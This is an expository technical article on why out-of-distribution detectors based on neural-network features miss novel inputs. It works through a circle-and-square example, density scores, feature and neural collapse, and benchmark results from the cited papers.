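# Why new inputs can look familiar in a neural network's learned features

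## Feature maps, density scores and learned invariance

A neural network that classifies images first turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and then chooses a label from those numbers alone. Engineers also use the features to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data, which is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. They measure how close a new input's features are to the training features, and treat a large distance as a sign that the network's answer may be unreliable. An input is novel if it comes from a different distribution than the training data, and familiar otherwise. The method works only if novel inputs get unusual features, which training does not guarantee. A network that learns a task also learns to ignore whatever doesn't help with that task, so an input that is novel only in an ignored respect can have ordinary features.

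### A blue circle among red shapes

Suppose an engineer trains a network to tell circles from squares, and every shape in the training pictures is red. The network's feature map $\phi$ turns a picture $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$, usually taken from the layer just before the output. A classifier then turns that vector into one number per label (the logits), and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

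Real feature maps produce hundreds of numbers, but this example uses only two. The first is positive for curved outlines and negative for cornered ones, and the second depends weakly on the shape's size. The features of red circles are scattered around (5, 0), and those of red squares around (−5, 0). Neither number depends on colour, because colour never helped to separate circles from squares.

Suppose the network is now given a blue circle. A red circle of the same outline and size has the features (5, 1), so the blue one does too. The classifier labels it "circle", which may well be right, but the features don't indicate that blue shapes are new to the network.

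### Three density scores

A density score is a number for how close an input's features lie to those of the training data, with low values read as novelty. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fitted one Gaussian (a bell-shaped cloud) to the features of each class. They computed a mean $\mu_c$ for every class $c$ and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together, which records how widely the features spread around their class means and in which directions. The score is

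$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

This score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Mahalanobis distance measures distance along each direction in units of the spread in that direction.

Suppose the red shapes vary around their class means with variance 2 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second, with no correlation. Inverting $\Sigma$ gives weights of 0.5 and 2. The blue circle at (5, 1) differs from the circle mean by 0 in the first feature and by 1 in the second, so its squared distance is 0.5·0² + 2·1² = 2. Its squared distance to the square mean is 0.5·10² + 2·1² = 52. The score is the negative of the smaller squared distance, −2.

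The engineer usually sets the threshold for the score so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, 95% of the points lie within a squared distance of about 6 from the mean, so the threshold here is −6. The blue circle scores −2 and passes as familiar. If the outline of a red star, another shape absent from the training pictures, puts it at (0, 1), its squared distance to either mean is 0.5·5² + 2·1² = 14.5. Its score is therefore −14.5, and the detector flags it. The detector treats the two pictures differently because the network's features change with outline but not with colour.

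Other scores drop the Gaussian assumption. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, rescaled every feature vector to length one, $z = \phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert_2$, and measured the distance to the $k$-th closest training vector $z_{(k)}$:

$$S_k(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2.$$

They used $k = 50$ for a network with 512 features that they had trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The threshold is set using only familiar data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes this distance for each of $n$ reference inputs, sorts the results in ascending order and uses the value at position $n(1-\alpha)$ as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated share of false alarms. If $k = 1$ and the training set contains the blue circle's red twin, the blue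 circle's distance is zero, so it gets the most familiar score possible.

A distance can also be part of the network itself. Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), which van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, introduced, replaces the softmax output with a comparison to one centroid $e_c$ per class, a running average of that class's transformed features:

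$$K_c(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\lVert W_c\,\phi(x) - e_c\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $W_c$ is a learned weight matrix, $n$ is the length of the centroid, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the value falls with distance. The predicted label is the class with the largest $K_c$, and that value is also the score, which is close to 1 near a centroid and close to 0 far from all of them. With centroids at the two class means, no extra weighting and $\sigma = 1$, the blue circle scores 0.78 and the star scores 0.0015.

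These methods remain in use. *probly* (2026), which documents implementations of current uncertainty methods, includes both DUQ and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU). Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues introduced DDU in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021). It scores an input by the density of its features under a mixture of Gaussians, one per class.

### Low density as a signal to ask for help

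A robot that sorts the shapes could act on the network's answer when the density score is above the threshold, and stop and call a person when it is below. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) motivate their work in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* with this kind of failsafe, in which a car or diagnostic system should defer a novel or ambiguous input to an expert.

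Density is useful here because the probability the network reports for its answer mostly reflects which side of the decision boundary an input falls on, and how far from it. The network would classify an input with features (50, 0) as a "circle" with near certainty, although the input's Mahalanobis score is about −1,012. Mukhoti and colleagues add that the probabilities are erratic on novel inputs. Several networks trained on the same data can be confident, unsure or anything in between about the same novel input.

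Feature density is better suited to measuring epistemic uncertainty, the part of uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data. By the definition that Mukhoti and colleagues use, epistemic uncertainty is high for an input of an unseen kind and falls once that input joins the training set. Feature density changes in the opposite direction, since it is low in an empty region and rises when a point from that region is added to the training data. So the network could learn something from a human answer where density is low. A classifier can also be unsure because an input is ambiguous, such as a handwritten digit halfway between a 3 and an 8, and more training data would not settle which digit it is. DDU therefore measures the two separately, using feature density for missing data and the spread of the softmax probabilities for ambiguity.

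The robot needs unfamiliar inputs to have low density, but the argument shows only that density behaves properly once the features are in the right place. Suppose the blue pieces are glass and the red ones are wood. Given a blue piece, the robot reads −2, grips it with the force suited to wood, and doesn't call anyone. Mukhoti and colleagues say that density stands in for epistemic uncertainty only under assumptions about the feature space. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, likewise finds that single-pass methods of this family rely on features whose distances reflect distances between inputs. Some of these methods try to ensure this with a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which keeps feature distances within fixed multiples of input distances.

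### Invariance, and who decides what matters

A feature map is invariant to a change if the change leaves the features as they were. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, describe invariance through pre-images. The pre-image of an input $x$ under $\phi$ is the set of all inputs with the same features,

$$\{x^* : \phi(x^*) = \phi(x)\}.$$

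One can define this set at several depths of the network: all inputs that match $x$ at a given layer, all that match it in the logits, or all that get the same label. Each set contains the one before it, because later stages compute from earlier ones. In the example, the pre-image at the feature layer contains the red circle and its blue, green and yellow copies. The set of inputs with the label "circle" is far larger and includes the odd input at (50, 0). A density score is useful because it can distinguish many inputs that share a label, but it gives the same score to all inputs in the same pre-image at the layer it uses.

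Ordinary network parts can map different inputs to the same features. Subsampling merges neighbouring positions in an image, and the common ReLU function sets every negative number to zero. Such invariance can be useful, because a circle that moves three pixels to the left is still a circle. Engineers use convolutional networks partly because their design builds in tolerance to such shifts.

Whether an invariance does harm depends on what the ignored change means. Jacobsen and colleagues judge this with an oracle $o$ outside the network, such as a human who assigns every input its proper label. A change $\Delta x$ is a nuisance if $o(x + \Delta x) = o(x)$, and semantic, or meaningful, if the two labels differ. For the same network, picture and features, the change from red to blue is a nuisance to an owner who sorts round pieces from square ones, but meaningful to an owner who must keep glass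 out of the gripper.

The DUQ paper gives a simple example of this. Two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the label is the sign of $x_1$, occasionally flipped at random. The most accurate rule ignores $x_2$. A new input, (1, 1000), is then a thousand standard deviations from the mean in $x_2$. If $x_2$ is a medical reading, as van Amersfoort and colleagues point out, a detector should flag this input, but if it is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the network is right to ignore it. The training data could be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires information from outside that data.

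### Identical features get identical scores

Let $s$ be any function that takes features and returns a score. If $\phi(x) = \phi(x')$, then $s(\phi(x)) = s(\phi(x'))$, because a function gives one output for each argument. Any threshold therefore accepts both the blue circle and its red twin or flags both. As long as the feature map stays fixed, neither a perfect density estimate nor a million more red shapes to fit it on would change this. The same is true of scores based on the output probabilities. As Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, the logits are themselves a function of the features.

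The statement assumes that the score depends on the input only through $\phi(x)$, which isn't true of some detectors. For their best results, Lee and colleagues shifted the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score before computing the features, and they also summed scores from several layers. An early layer may still respond to colour, so the blue circle and its twin may differ there. For a detector that reads several layers, the statement still applies if $\phi(x)$ is replaced by the longer list of features from all those layers.

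Exactly equal feature vectors are the extreme case. If two feature vectors are only close, any score that varies smoothly still gives them similar values. If the features of novel and familiar inputs partly overlap, every score makes some errors, and the number depends on the amount of overlap.

### Kinds of novelty and how researchers grade detectors

Novel inputs differ from the training data in two main ways. A red star belongs to an unseen class, so every label the network can give is wrong. Li and colleagues call this a semantic shift. A covariate shift changes the style of the input but not its label, as when type replaces handwriting or cartoons replace photographs. If the network's owner cares only about outlines, the blue circle is a covariate shift and an alarm would be unnecessary.

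*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) calls a property like redness in the example a domain feature, meaning that all the training data share it and it therefore carries no information about the class. In the paper's own example, which is similar to the blue circle, a model might label Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur and ignore the purple.

Researchers also group novel inputs by how much they resemble the training data. For the shape sorter, an ellipse would be near-distribution novelty and a photograph of a harbour would be far-distribution novelty. Near cases are usually harder to detect, and how much harder depends on the features.

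Two figures summarise a detector's performance. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen novel input gets a more novel-looking score than a randomly chosen familiar one; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. FPR@95 is the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones, so lower is better. ("False positive" here means a novel input that passes, because the convention treats "familiar" as the positive answer.)

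AUROC and FPR@95 can give very different impressions. Lee and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 on novel inputs, photographs of house numbers. Their plain Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.939, which seems safe, but at the 95% threshold it let 45.5% of the house numbers through. Adding the pixel shift and the extra layers raised AUROC to 0.991 and cut the share let through to 3.6%. FPR@95 is more informative for a robot that asks for help below a threshold, because it gives the share of novel inputs on which the robot would act alone.

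By the same measure, Sun and colleagues' best nearest-neighbour detector for CIFAR-10 accepted more novel images when they resembled the training images. It accepted 11.1% on average over five common test sets, but 38.8% of the images in CIFAR-100, which contains similar small photographs of other classes.

### Feature collapse, neural collapse and a badly fitted density

Feature collapse happens when a network maps novel inputs onto, or very near, the features of familiar ones. The term comes from the 2020 DUQ paper. In a follow-up a year later, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a network on two classes of points in the plane, each a round blob, and then fed it a grid of unrelated points. The network squeezed the plane almost to a single line, and one marked point that had started well away from both blobs landed on top of class data. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality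 of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, attribute this to discarded information. They argue that a network can drop a large part of its input and still do well on the training distribution, but a shift in the dropped information then can't be detected from the features. Valentin (2022) writes in a master's thesis, *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, that the model never learned to map the new inputs differently and that training may not have encouraged it to.

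Photographs of a new class can also have features similar to those of a training class. Li and colleagues trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' features fell mostly among the cats', and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

Neural collapse concerns a network's training inputs, though it is easily confused with the effect that makes new inputs look familiar. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named it in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. Late in training, after the network has stopped making errors on its training data, the features of each class shrink towards their class mean until almost no variation within the class remains. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep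 Learning* (2022) reports that this need not carry over even to test images from the same source.

The spread of the red shapes' features does not determine where novel inputs land. If that spread shrank to a tenth and the star's features stayed the same, the star's score would drop from −14.5 to −1,450, and the detector would easily catch it. But the blue circle would still have exactly the same features as the red circle, so the detector could not tell them apart.

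This may be why the evidence on neural collapse and detection is mixed. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found that stronger neural collapse improved detection but worsened generalisation to new distributions. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls features towards their class centres, made detection worse. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) argues that when training data come from a single domain, such as one type of sensor, collapse leaves the features insensitive to changes of domain. Tight clusters leave more of the feature space empty, which helps detection only if novel inputs land in that empty space.

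A detector can also fail when the features are good but the density model fits them badly. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on the features of each class and found that they did not follow a Gaussian distribution, which the Mahalanobis score assumes. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the length of the feature vectors, which varies in ways the fitted Gaussians do not predict and so distorts the score.

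Changing the score while keeping the same network can reveal a bad fit. On one of the five test sets of Sun and colleagues, the Mahalanobis score accepted 67.7% of the novel images as familiar, while the nearest-neighbour score accepted only 18.5%. The network's features therefore contained information that distinguished many of these images from familiar ones, but the Mahalanobis score missed it. On the house numbers the order was reversed, with 9.2% for Mahalanobis and 28.0% for nearest neighbours, so neither score is better on every test set.

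## How training removes differences that the labels do not need

We assumed that the shape sorter's features ignored colour. A real network starts with random weights, or with weights from earlier training on varied photographs, and its features usually respond to colour at first. Several parts of the training procedure then weaken that response.

### What the label loss leaves open

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Suppose the shape sorter computes a single feature,

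$$z = a\,c + b\,r,$$

where $c$ is 1 for circles and −1 for squares, and $r$ is redness, 1 for a red picture and 0 for a blue one. Every training picture has $r = 1$, so the term $b\,r$ adds the same constant to every feature, and the output layer can subtract it again. The cross-entropy is therefore as low with $b = 3$ as with $b = 0$. With $b = 3$, a blue circle lies three units away from its red twin and a detector might notice it. With $b = 0$ the two coincide. The labels favour neither value, so the outcome depends on the starting weights and on everything else in the training procedure.

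Size is a slightly different case because it varies in the training pictures but is unrelated to the label. If it affected the logits, it would add noise to the predictions and raise the loss, so training removes its effect on them. The features can still encode size in a direction that the output layer does not use.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* adds that the output layer passes very little gradient back to such directions. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the features is

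$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = W^\top (p - y),$$

where $W$ is the output layer's weight matrix, $p$ the vector of predicted probabilities, and $y$ a vector with 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. The entries of $p - y$ sum to zero, so with $C$ classes the gradient can point in at most $C - 1$ independent directions. ResNet-50, a common image network, has 2,048 features. If it learns six classes, the labels act on at most five directions of the feature space at any one step.

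### Weight decay and neural collapse

Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the loss. *Beyond the Class Subspace* shows the effect in a linear model. The input is $x = y\,a + s$, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1, $a$ is the direction that distinguishes the classes, and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. The features are $z = Ax$, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-y\,w^\top A x}\right)\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert w\rVert^2 + \lVert A\rVert^2\right).$$

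Any part of $A$ that responds to directions perpendicular to $a$ increases the penalty without affecting the prediction, so the best $A$ has no such part. A new input that differs from a familiar one only by a perpendicular shift $\delta$ then gets the same features, because $A\delta = 0$. In the one-feature example, weight decay selects $b = 0$.

How far a weight shrinks depends on the length of training. The paper's ResNet-50 runs used a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005. With plain gradient descent at these settings, a weight that is changed only by weight decay is multiplied by 1 − 0.1·0.0005 = 0.99995 at each step. The training run on images of colon tissue took about 55,000 steps, which would shrink such a weight to 6% of its initial size at a constant learning rate. Momentum speeds up the decay, and a falling learning rate slows it down. But few weights in a real network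 are used only for colour. A weight that also helps to find outlines still gets gradients from the labels, so it keeps some of its response to colour.

In neural collapse, the training features of each class shrink to their mean, which also removes variation. The means of $C$ classes span at most $C - 1$ directions, so the training features no longer vary in all other directions. *Beyond the Class Subspace* treats this as the extreme form of what it calls Domain-Sensitivity Collapse, and argues that the network maps changes of domain into those directions, where they vanish.

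But neural collapse describes only training inputs. The training features may not vary in some direction because no input can move the features that way, or because only a blue shape would. Measurements of training features alone can't distinguish these two cases.

### Augmentation and contrastive losses

Engineers often add altered copies of the training images, with the same labels, to make a network more robust. If the shape sorter's engineer recolours the pictures at random, the network sees blue circles labelled "circle", and any influence of colour on the logits now raises the loss. This augmentation therefore pushes the network to drop colour information that it previously just didn't need.

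Supervised contrastive learning applies the same pressure directly to the features. Its loss falls when images with the same label have more similar features than images with different labels. Yang and colleagues gave the network two copies of each image, altered by random crops, flips, colour changes and conversion to grey. A feature that records colour makes the two copies' features less similar, which raises the loss even if an output layer would have ignored that feature.

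The group compared this method with cross-entropy by training ResNet-50 networks on single-domain datasets, such as satellite images or photographs of food, and testing them on images from other domains. *Beyond the Class Subspace* swaps the roles of familiar and novel inputs in the earlier definition of FPR@95. It defines FPR@95 as the share of familiar inputs that a detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of the novel ones, so lower is still better. The 2025 paper appears to use the same definition.

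With the nearest-neighbour score, the average over ten datasets was 32.9% for contrastive training and 25.8% for cross-entropy. The difference may not come from the training method alone, because the cross-entropy network started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection, while the contrastive network started from random weights.

The Mahalanobis results are harder to interpret. For the contrastive network trained on colon tissue, Yang and colleagues report 57.1%, but *Beyond the Class Subspace* reports 4.1%. The two papers' nearest-neighbour figures for this network agree closely (21.8% and 22.0%), so the discrepancy probably comes from how the group computed the Mahalanobis score. In the later paper, contrastive training gave better Mahalanobis results than cross-entropy on three of eight datasets and much worse results on three others. These experiments don't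 establish that a contrastive loss generally removes more domain information than cross-entropy does.

### Why deep kernel learning favours collapse

Deep kernel learning replaces a neural network's output layer with a Gaussian process, which predicts from a new point's similarity to the training points and becomes less certain as that similarity falls. The network computes features, and a kernel turns the distance between two feature vectors into a similarity. Van Amersfoort and colleagues argued in 2021 that the training objective itself favours collapsed features, even though the method seems well suited to detecting novel inputs.

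The objective combines a term for fitting the data with a penalty for complexity. Late in training the first term settles near a constant, which leaves the penalty

$$\log \left| K + \sigma^2 I \right|,$$

where $K$ contains the similarities between all pairs of training points and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the observation noise. For two points with similarity $k$, the determinant is $(1+\sigma^2)^2 - k^2$, which is smallest when the points have identical features and $k = 1$. Suppose $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ and the kernel is $k = e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the features. The penalty is about 0 at a distance of 2 and −3.5 at a distance of 0.1. The network can therefore lower its loss by moving features closer together, as long as it still fits the labels.

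The determinant is computed only from training points, so the effect on new inputs is indirect. A network can bring the training features together by becoming less sensitive to changes in its input along some directions. New inputs that differ from the training data in those directions then have features close to the training features.

To test the prediction, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two variants of deep kernel learning on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary network and measured how well each detected photographs of house numbers. One variant reached an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance, and the other reached 0.876. Their classification accuracies were almost the same, 93.6% and 93.7%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. Both variants reached about 0.96 with a network constrained to preserve distances between inputs, but that network also had a different architecture,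 so the constraint may not explain the whole gain.

### A theorem for training data from one domain

Yang and colleagues set out to prove that a classifier trained on a single domain must lose its domain features. They express the loss in terms of mutual information. $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits that knowing $A$ provides about $B$, and it is zero if the two are independent. The entropy $H(A)$ is the average number of bits it takes to record $A$. The input $x$ consists of domain features $x_d$ and class features $x_y$, and the theorem has four premises:

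- The domain features and the class features are independent, $I(x_d; x_y) = 0$. The shade of red, for instance, provides no information about the outline.
- All training data belong to one domain, and within it the class features determine the label $y$.
- The learned features $z$ are a fixed function of the input and are sufficient, which means that they keep everything the input reveals about the label: $I(x; y \mid z) = 0$.
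- Among all sufficient features, training finds those that minimise the information-bottleneck loss $\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$. It charges for every bit that the features keep about the input and gives credit, weighted by $\beta$, for bits about the label.

It follows that $I(x_d; z) = 0$, so the features contain no domain information at all.

The proof compares the losses of all sufficient features. Because $z$ is a function of the input, $I(x;z)$ equals $H(z)$. Sufficient features all contain the same amount of information about the label, so the second term of the loss is constant and their losses differ only in $H(z)$. Features that depend on the domain part alone can't predict the label, so they are not sufficient. Features that depend on both parts need extra bits for the domain part, so features that depend on the class part alone have the lowest loss.

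For example, if circles and squares are equally common, a feature that records only the label takes one bit. If half of each shape are light red and half are dark red, a feature that also records the shade takes two bits. It predicts the label no better, so its loss is one bit higher.

Most of these premises do not hold in real training. Ordinary networks minimise cross-entropy, which does not penalise $I(x;z)$, and weight decay penalises large weights rather than stored information. The theorem also describes only the minimum of the loss, and gradient descent may end somewhere else, especially if it starts from pretrained weights that already carry domain information. Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice.

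Sufficiency is also doubtful. In the group's later tests, ResNet-50 classified 99.7% of colon images correctly but only 52.9% of food photographs, so its food features are very unlikely to have kept everything relevant to the label. Treating domain and class features as independent is an idealisation too, because lighting or staining may differ somewhat between classes.

Even if all the premises hold, the theorem doesn't directly cover novel inputs, because its mutual information is computed over the training distribution, which contains no blue shapes. For example, a feature map could return the label for every red shape and a third value for every blue one. It would meet all four premises and store nothing about shades of red, yet it would detect every blue shape. Predicting a detection failure therefore also requires assuming that the network applies the same rule to blue shapes as to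 red ones. This is plausible for a network whose response to colour has decayed, but the theorem does not prove it.

### What partial loss means for detection

Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality to extend the argument to features that keep some domain information. The inequality gives the lowest error rate that any detector can reach with a given amount of information. If half the images come from the training domain and half from elsewhere, it reads

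$$H_b(e) \ge 1 - I, \qquad H_b(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e),$$

where $e$ is the detector's error rate and $I$ the information in the features about where an image comes from, in bits. With 0.1 bits, every detector makes at least 32% errors, and with 0.5 bits at least 11%.

The inequality also works in reverse, so a low error rate proves that the features contain domain information. Because the score may fail to use that information, a high error rate doesn't prove that it is absent. The paper acknowledges this and doesn't claim to have measured zero domain information in any trained network.

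The paper's abstract reports an FPR@95 of 53% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for models trained on medical images. In the detailed results, however, 53.0% is the average over eight datasets from other domains, for a ResNet-50 trained on colon tissue and using the highest softmax probability as the score. On the digits alone the figure is 38.2%, so a threshold that catches 95% of the digits also flags 38.2% of ordinary colon images. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores do somewhat better on the digits, with 27.7% and 26.7%, but these error rates are still high for images that a pathologist would easily tell apart from tissue.

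Results on the other datasets show how much detection depends on the score. With the threshold set to miss 5% of novel images, the Mahalanobis score wrongly flagged 12.5% of familiar images, averaged over all eight datasets, compared with 53.0% for softmax probabilities from the same network. On an equal mixture of novel and familiar images, the Mahalanobis error rate is 8.75%. By Fano's inequality, the features must then contain at least 0.57 bits, out of a possible 1, about whether an image is novel or familiar, so this network had not reached the theorem's ideal of zero.

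Better evidence that training removes domain information comes from DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a very wide range of images. With its original features, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR@95 of 0.9% on images from other domains. After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the network on each dataset's labels, the average rose to 25.4%. The architecture and starting weights were the same, so the increase must come from the fine-tuning.

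### The class subspace and effective rank

*Beyond the Class Subspace*, from the same group, describes the loss in terms of geometry, which makes it easier to measure. The paper splits the covariance of the training features into two parts,

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_{\text{between}} + \Sigma_{\text{within}},$$

one for the differences between class means and one for the spread around them. When the within-class part is small, nearly all the variance lies in about $C - 1$ directions. The paper calls the space that these leading directions span the class subspace.

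Effective rank expresses how many directions the variance occupies. If $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal direction, then

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \ln \hat\lambda_i\right).$$

The effective rank equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and 2,048 if it is spread evenly over 2,048 directions. In the example with two features, the first feature has a variance of 2 within each class, and the class means at 5 and −5 add 25, for a total of 27. The second feature has a variance of 0.5. The two features therefore account for 98.2% and 1.8% of the total variance, which gives an effective rank of 1.10.

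The paper reports measurements from ResNet-50 models trained with cross-entropy on eight datasets, with about a third of the classes withheld each time. The table combines these measurements with Mahalanobis score results on images from other domains.

| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Effective rank | Rank / classes | Within-class variance | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon (tissue slides) | 46,650 | 6 | 5.2 | 0.86 | 0.9% | 12.7% |
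| Fashion (clothing) | 31,500 | 7 | 6.2 | 0.88 | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| Food | 50,250 | 67 | 65.3 | 0.97 | 2.0% | 52.2% |
| Tissue (kidney microscopy) | 108,060 | 5 | 5.3 | 1.06 | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| Yoga (poses) | 2,307 | 4 | 4.5 | 1.13 | 65.1% | 30.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 14,625 | 7 | 8.1 | 1.15 | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Garbage | 2,310 | 6 | 79.0 | 13.2 | 77.2% | 14.5% |
| Rock | 1,245 | 5 | 307.9 | 61.6 | 89.5% | 46.5% |

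On six of the eight datasets, the effective rank is between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, although the network has 2,048 features. *Beyond the Class Subspace* attributes the two exceptions, Garbage and Rock, to variety within their classes that the network can't remove without losing information needed for classification.

The length of training may explain part of the contrast. The three smallest datasets, Rock, Yoga and Garbage, also have the largest shares of within-class variance. All the networks trained for 300 passes over their data, which came to about 1,500 steps for Rock and 55,000 for Colon. By the earlier calculation, a weight without any other gradient would keep 93% of its size on Rock and 6% on Colon.

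A high effective rank doesn't guarantee good detection either. Rock has by far the highest rank, but its FPR@95 of 46.5% is much worse than those of Colon and Tissue, whose ranks are close to the number of classes. The variance that Rock's features retain may have little to do with how rocks differ from other images.

### When distance scores must fail

The paper supports the geometric account with a theorem about the nearest-neighbour score. Let $P$ project a feature vector onto the class subspace and $P_\perp$ onto everything outside it. Suppose that the outside part is small, with an average squared length (the paper calls this energy) of at most $\tau^2$. For two such vectors, leaving out the outside part changes their squared distance by at most $4\tau^2$ on average. If novel and familiar inputs also differ by no more than $\varepsilon$ inside the class subspace, the theorem states that

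$$W_1\left(S_{\text{familiar}}, S_{\text{novel}}\right) \le \varepsilon + 4\tau^2,$$

where $W_1$ is the average amount by which one would have to shift the scores of one group to match those of the other.

The printed bound is too tight, because the score uses ordinary distances and the $4\tau^2$ term applies to squared distances. Suppose the familiar features fill the class subspace densely, and the novel features match them within that subspace but also extend 0.1 outside it. The scores then differ by about 0.1, while the formula allows only 0.04. A correct bound would contain a multiple of $\tau$ and would still support the general conclusion that the scores are similar if both $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$ are small.

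The argument depends heavily on the assumption that novel inputs also have little energy outside the class subspace. This matters most for the Mahalanobis score, which magnifies deviations in directions with little variance. In practice, engineers add a small constant to each variance to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.01, a novel input that deviates by 0.3 in a direction with no variance gains 0.3²/0.01 = 9 in squared distance, which alone exceeds the limit of 6 in the shape example. An input that deviates by only 0.01 gains 0.01 and passes.

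Five different choices of withheld classes per dataset gave 30 splits for the six datasets with low effective rank and 10 for Garbage and Rock. After ordinary training, novel inputs had more energy outside the class subspace on average than familiar ones in 28 of the 30 splits, and in all 10 of the others. Even the networks with low effective rank therefore usually responded to novelty in directions that the labels don't use.

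These counts show that a difference exists but not how large it is, and its size determines whether a detector can use it. On Tissue it was large enough for some scores. With the same set of networks, FPR@95 was 76.7% for softmax probabilities, 31.5% for nearest neighbours and 3.7% for Mahalanobis. Virtual-logit matching (ViM), which adds the length of the part outside the main subspace to the logits, reached 5.0%. Mahalanobis and ViM, the two scores that emphasise directions with little variance, did far better than the others, as one would expect if the signal had survived in those directions. On Food, none of the eight scores in the comparison got below 50%.

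### A loss that tightens classes

If tight classes are part of the problem, tightening them further should make detection worse. *Don't Collapse Your Features* tested this with CenterLoss, the penalty that pulls features towards their class centres. The author trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with and without the penalty. The detector scaled features from an early and a late layer to length one, then computed the Mahalanobis distance. A small additional network combined this distance with the similarity to the nearest class mean and the spread of the predicted probabilities.

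| | Without CenterLoss | With CenterLoss |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| AUROC, house numbers | 0.937 | 0.916 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-100 (50 unrelated classes) | 0.908 | 0.896 |
| AUROC, random noise | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Average AUROC | 0.948 | 0.937 |

CenterLoss slightly improved classification but lowered AUROC on all three test sets. The author suggests that overly tight clusters distort the covariance used in the Mahalanobis distance, or make inputs that fall between classes harder to detect, but did not test either explanation.

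The evidence is weak. Each column comes from a single training run. In five runs with different random seeds, the version with CenterLoss averaged 0.934 and varied by ±0.0085, so a gap of 0.012 is only slightly larger than the variation between runs. The small additional network had also trained on other house-number images and random noise, so CIFAR-100 is the only test on a kind of image it had not seen.

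## New classes that resemble the training classes

The CenterLoss detectors scored lower on CIFAR-100 than on house numbers or noise. CIFAR-100 is near-distribution novelty for a network trained on CIFAR-10, because its images resemble the training images but show other classes. Researchers classify whole test sets as near or far, mostly by how closely their classes are related to the training classes, and no fixed distance separates the two groups.

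### How researchers build near-distribution tests

In a common small-scale test, a network is trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is treated as novel, or the reverse. Both collections contain colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, so image quality does little to distinguish them. They share no classes, but some of their classes are similar. For example, the truck class in CIFAR-10 excludes pickup trucks, which have their own class in CIFAR-100.

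OpenOOD v1.5 is a protocol that fixes test sets, data splits and metrics so researchers can compare results across papers. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), and the far sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For networks trained on ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class set, the near sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far sets are iNaturalist (wild plants), Textures and OpenImage-O (varied photographs).

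SSB-hard contains images from ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes. Its classes were selected for being close to the 1,000 ImageNet-1K training classes in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. ImageNet-OOD also draws on ImageNet-21K, but includes only classes that don't overlap in meaning with the training classes. Since the familiar and novel photographs have a similar origin, a detector can't rely on differences in style.

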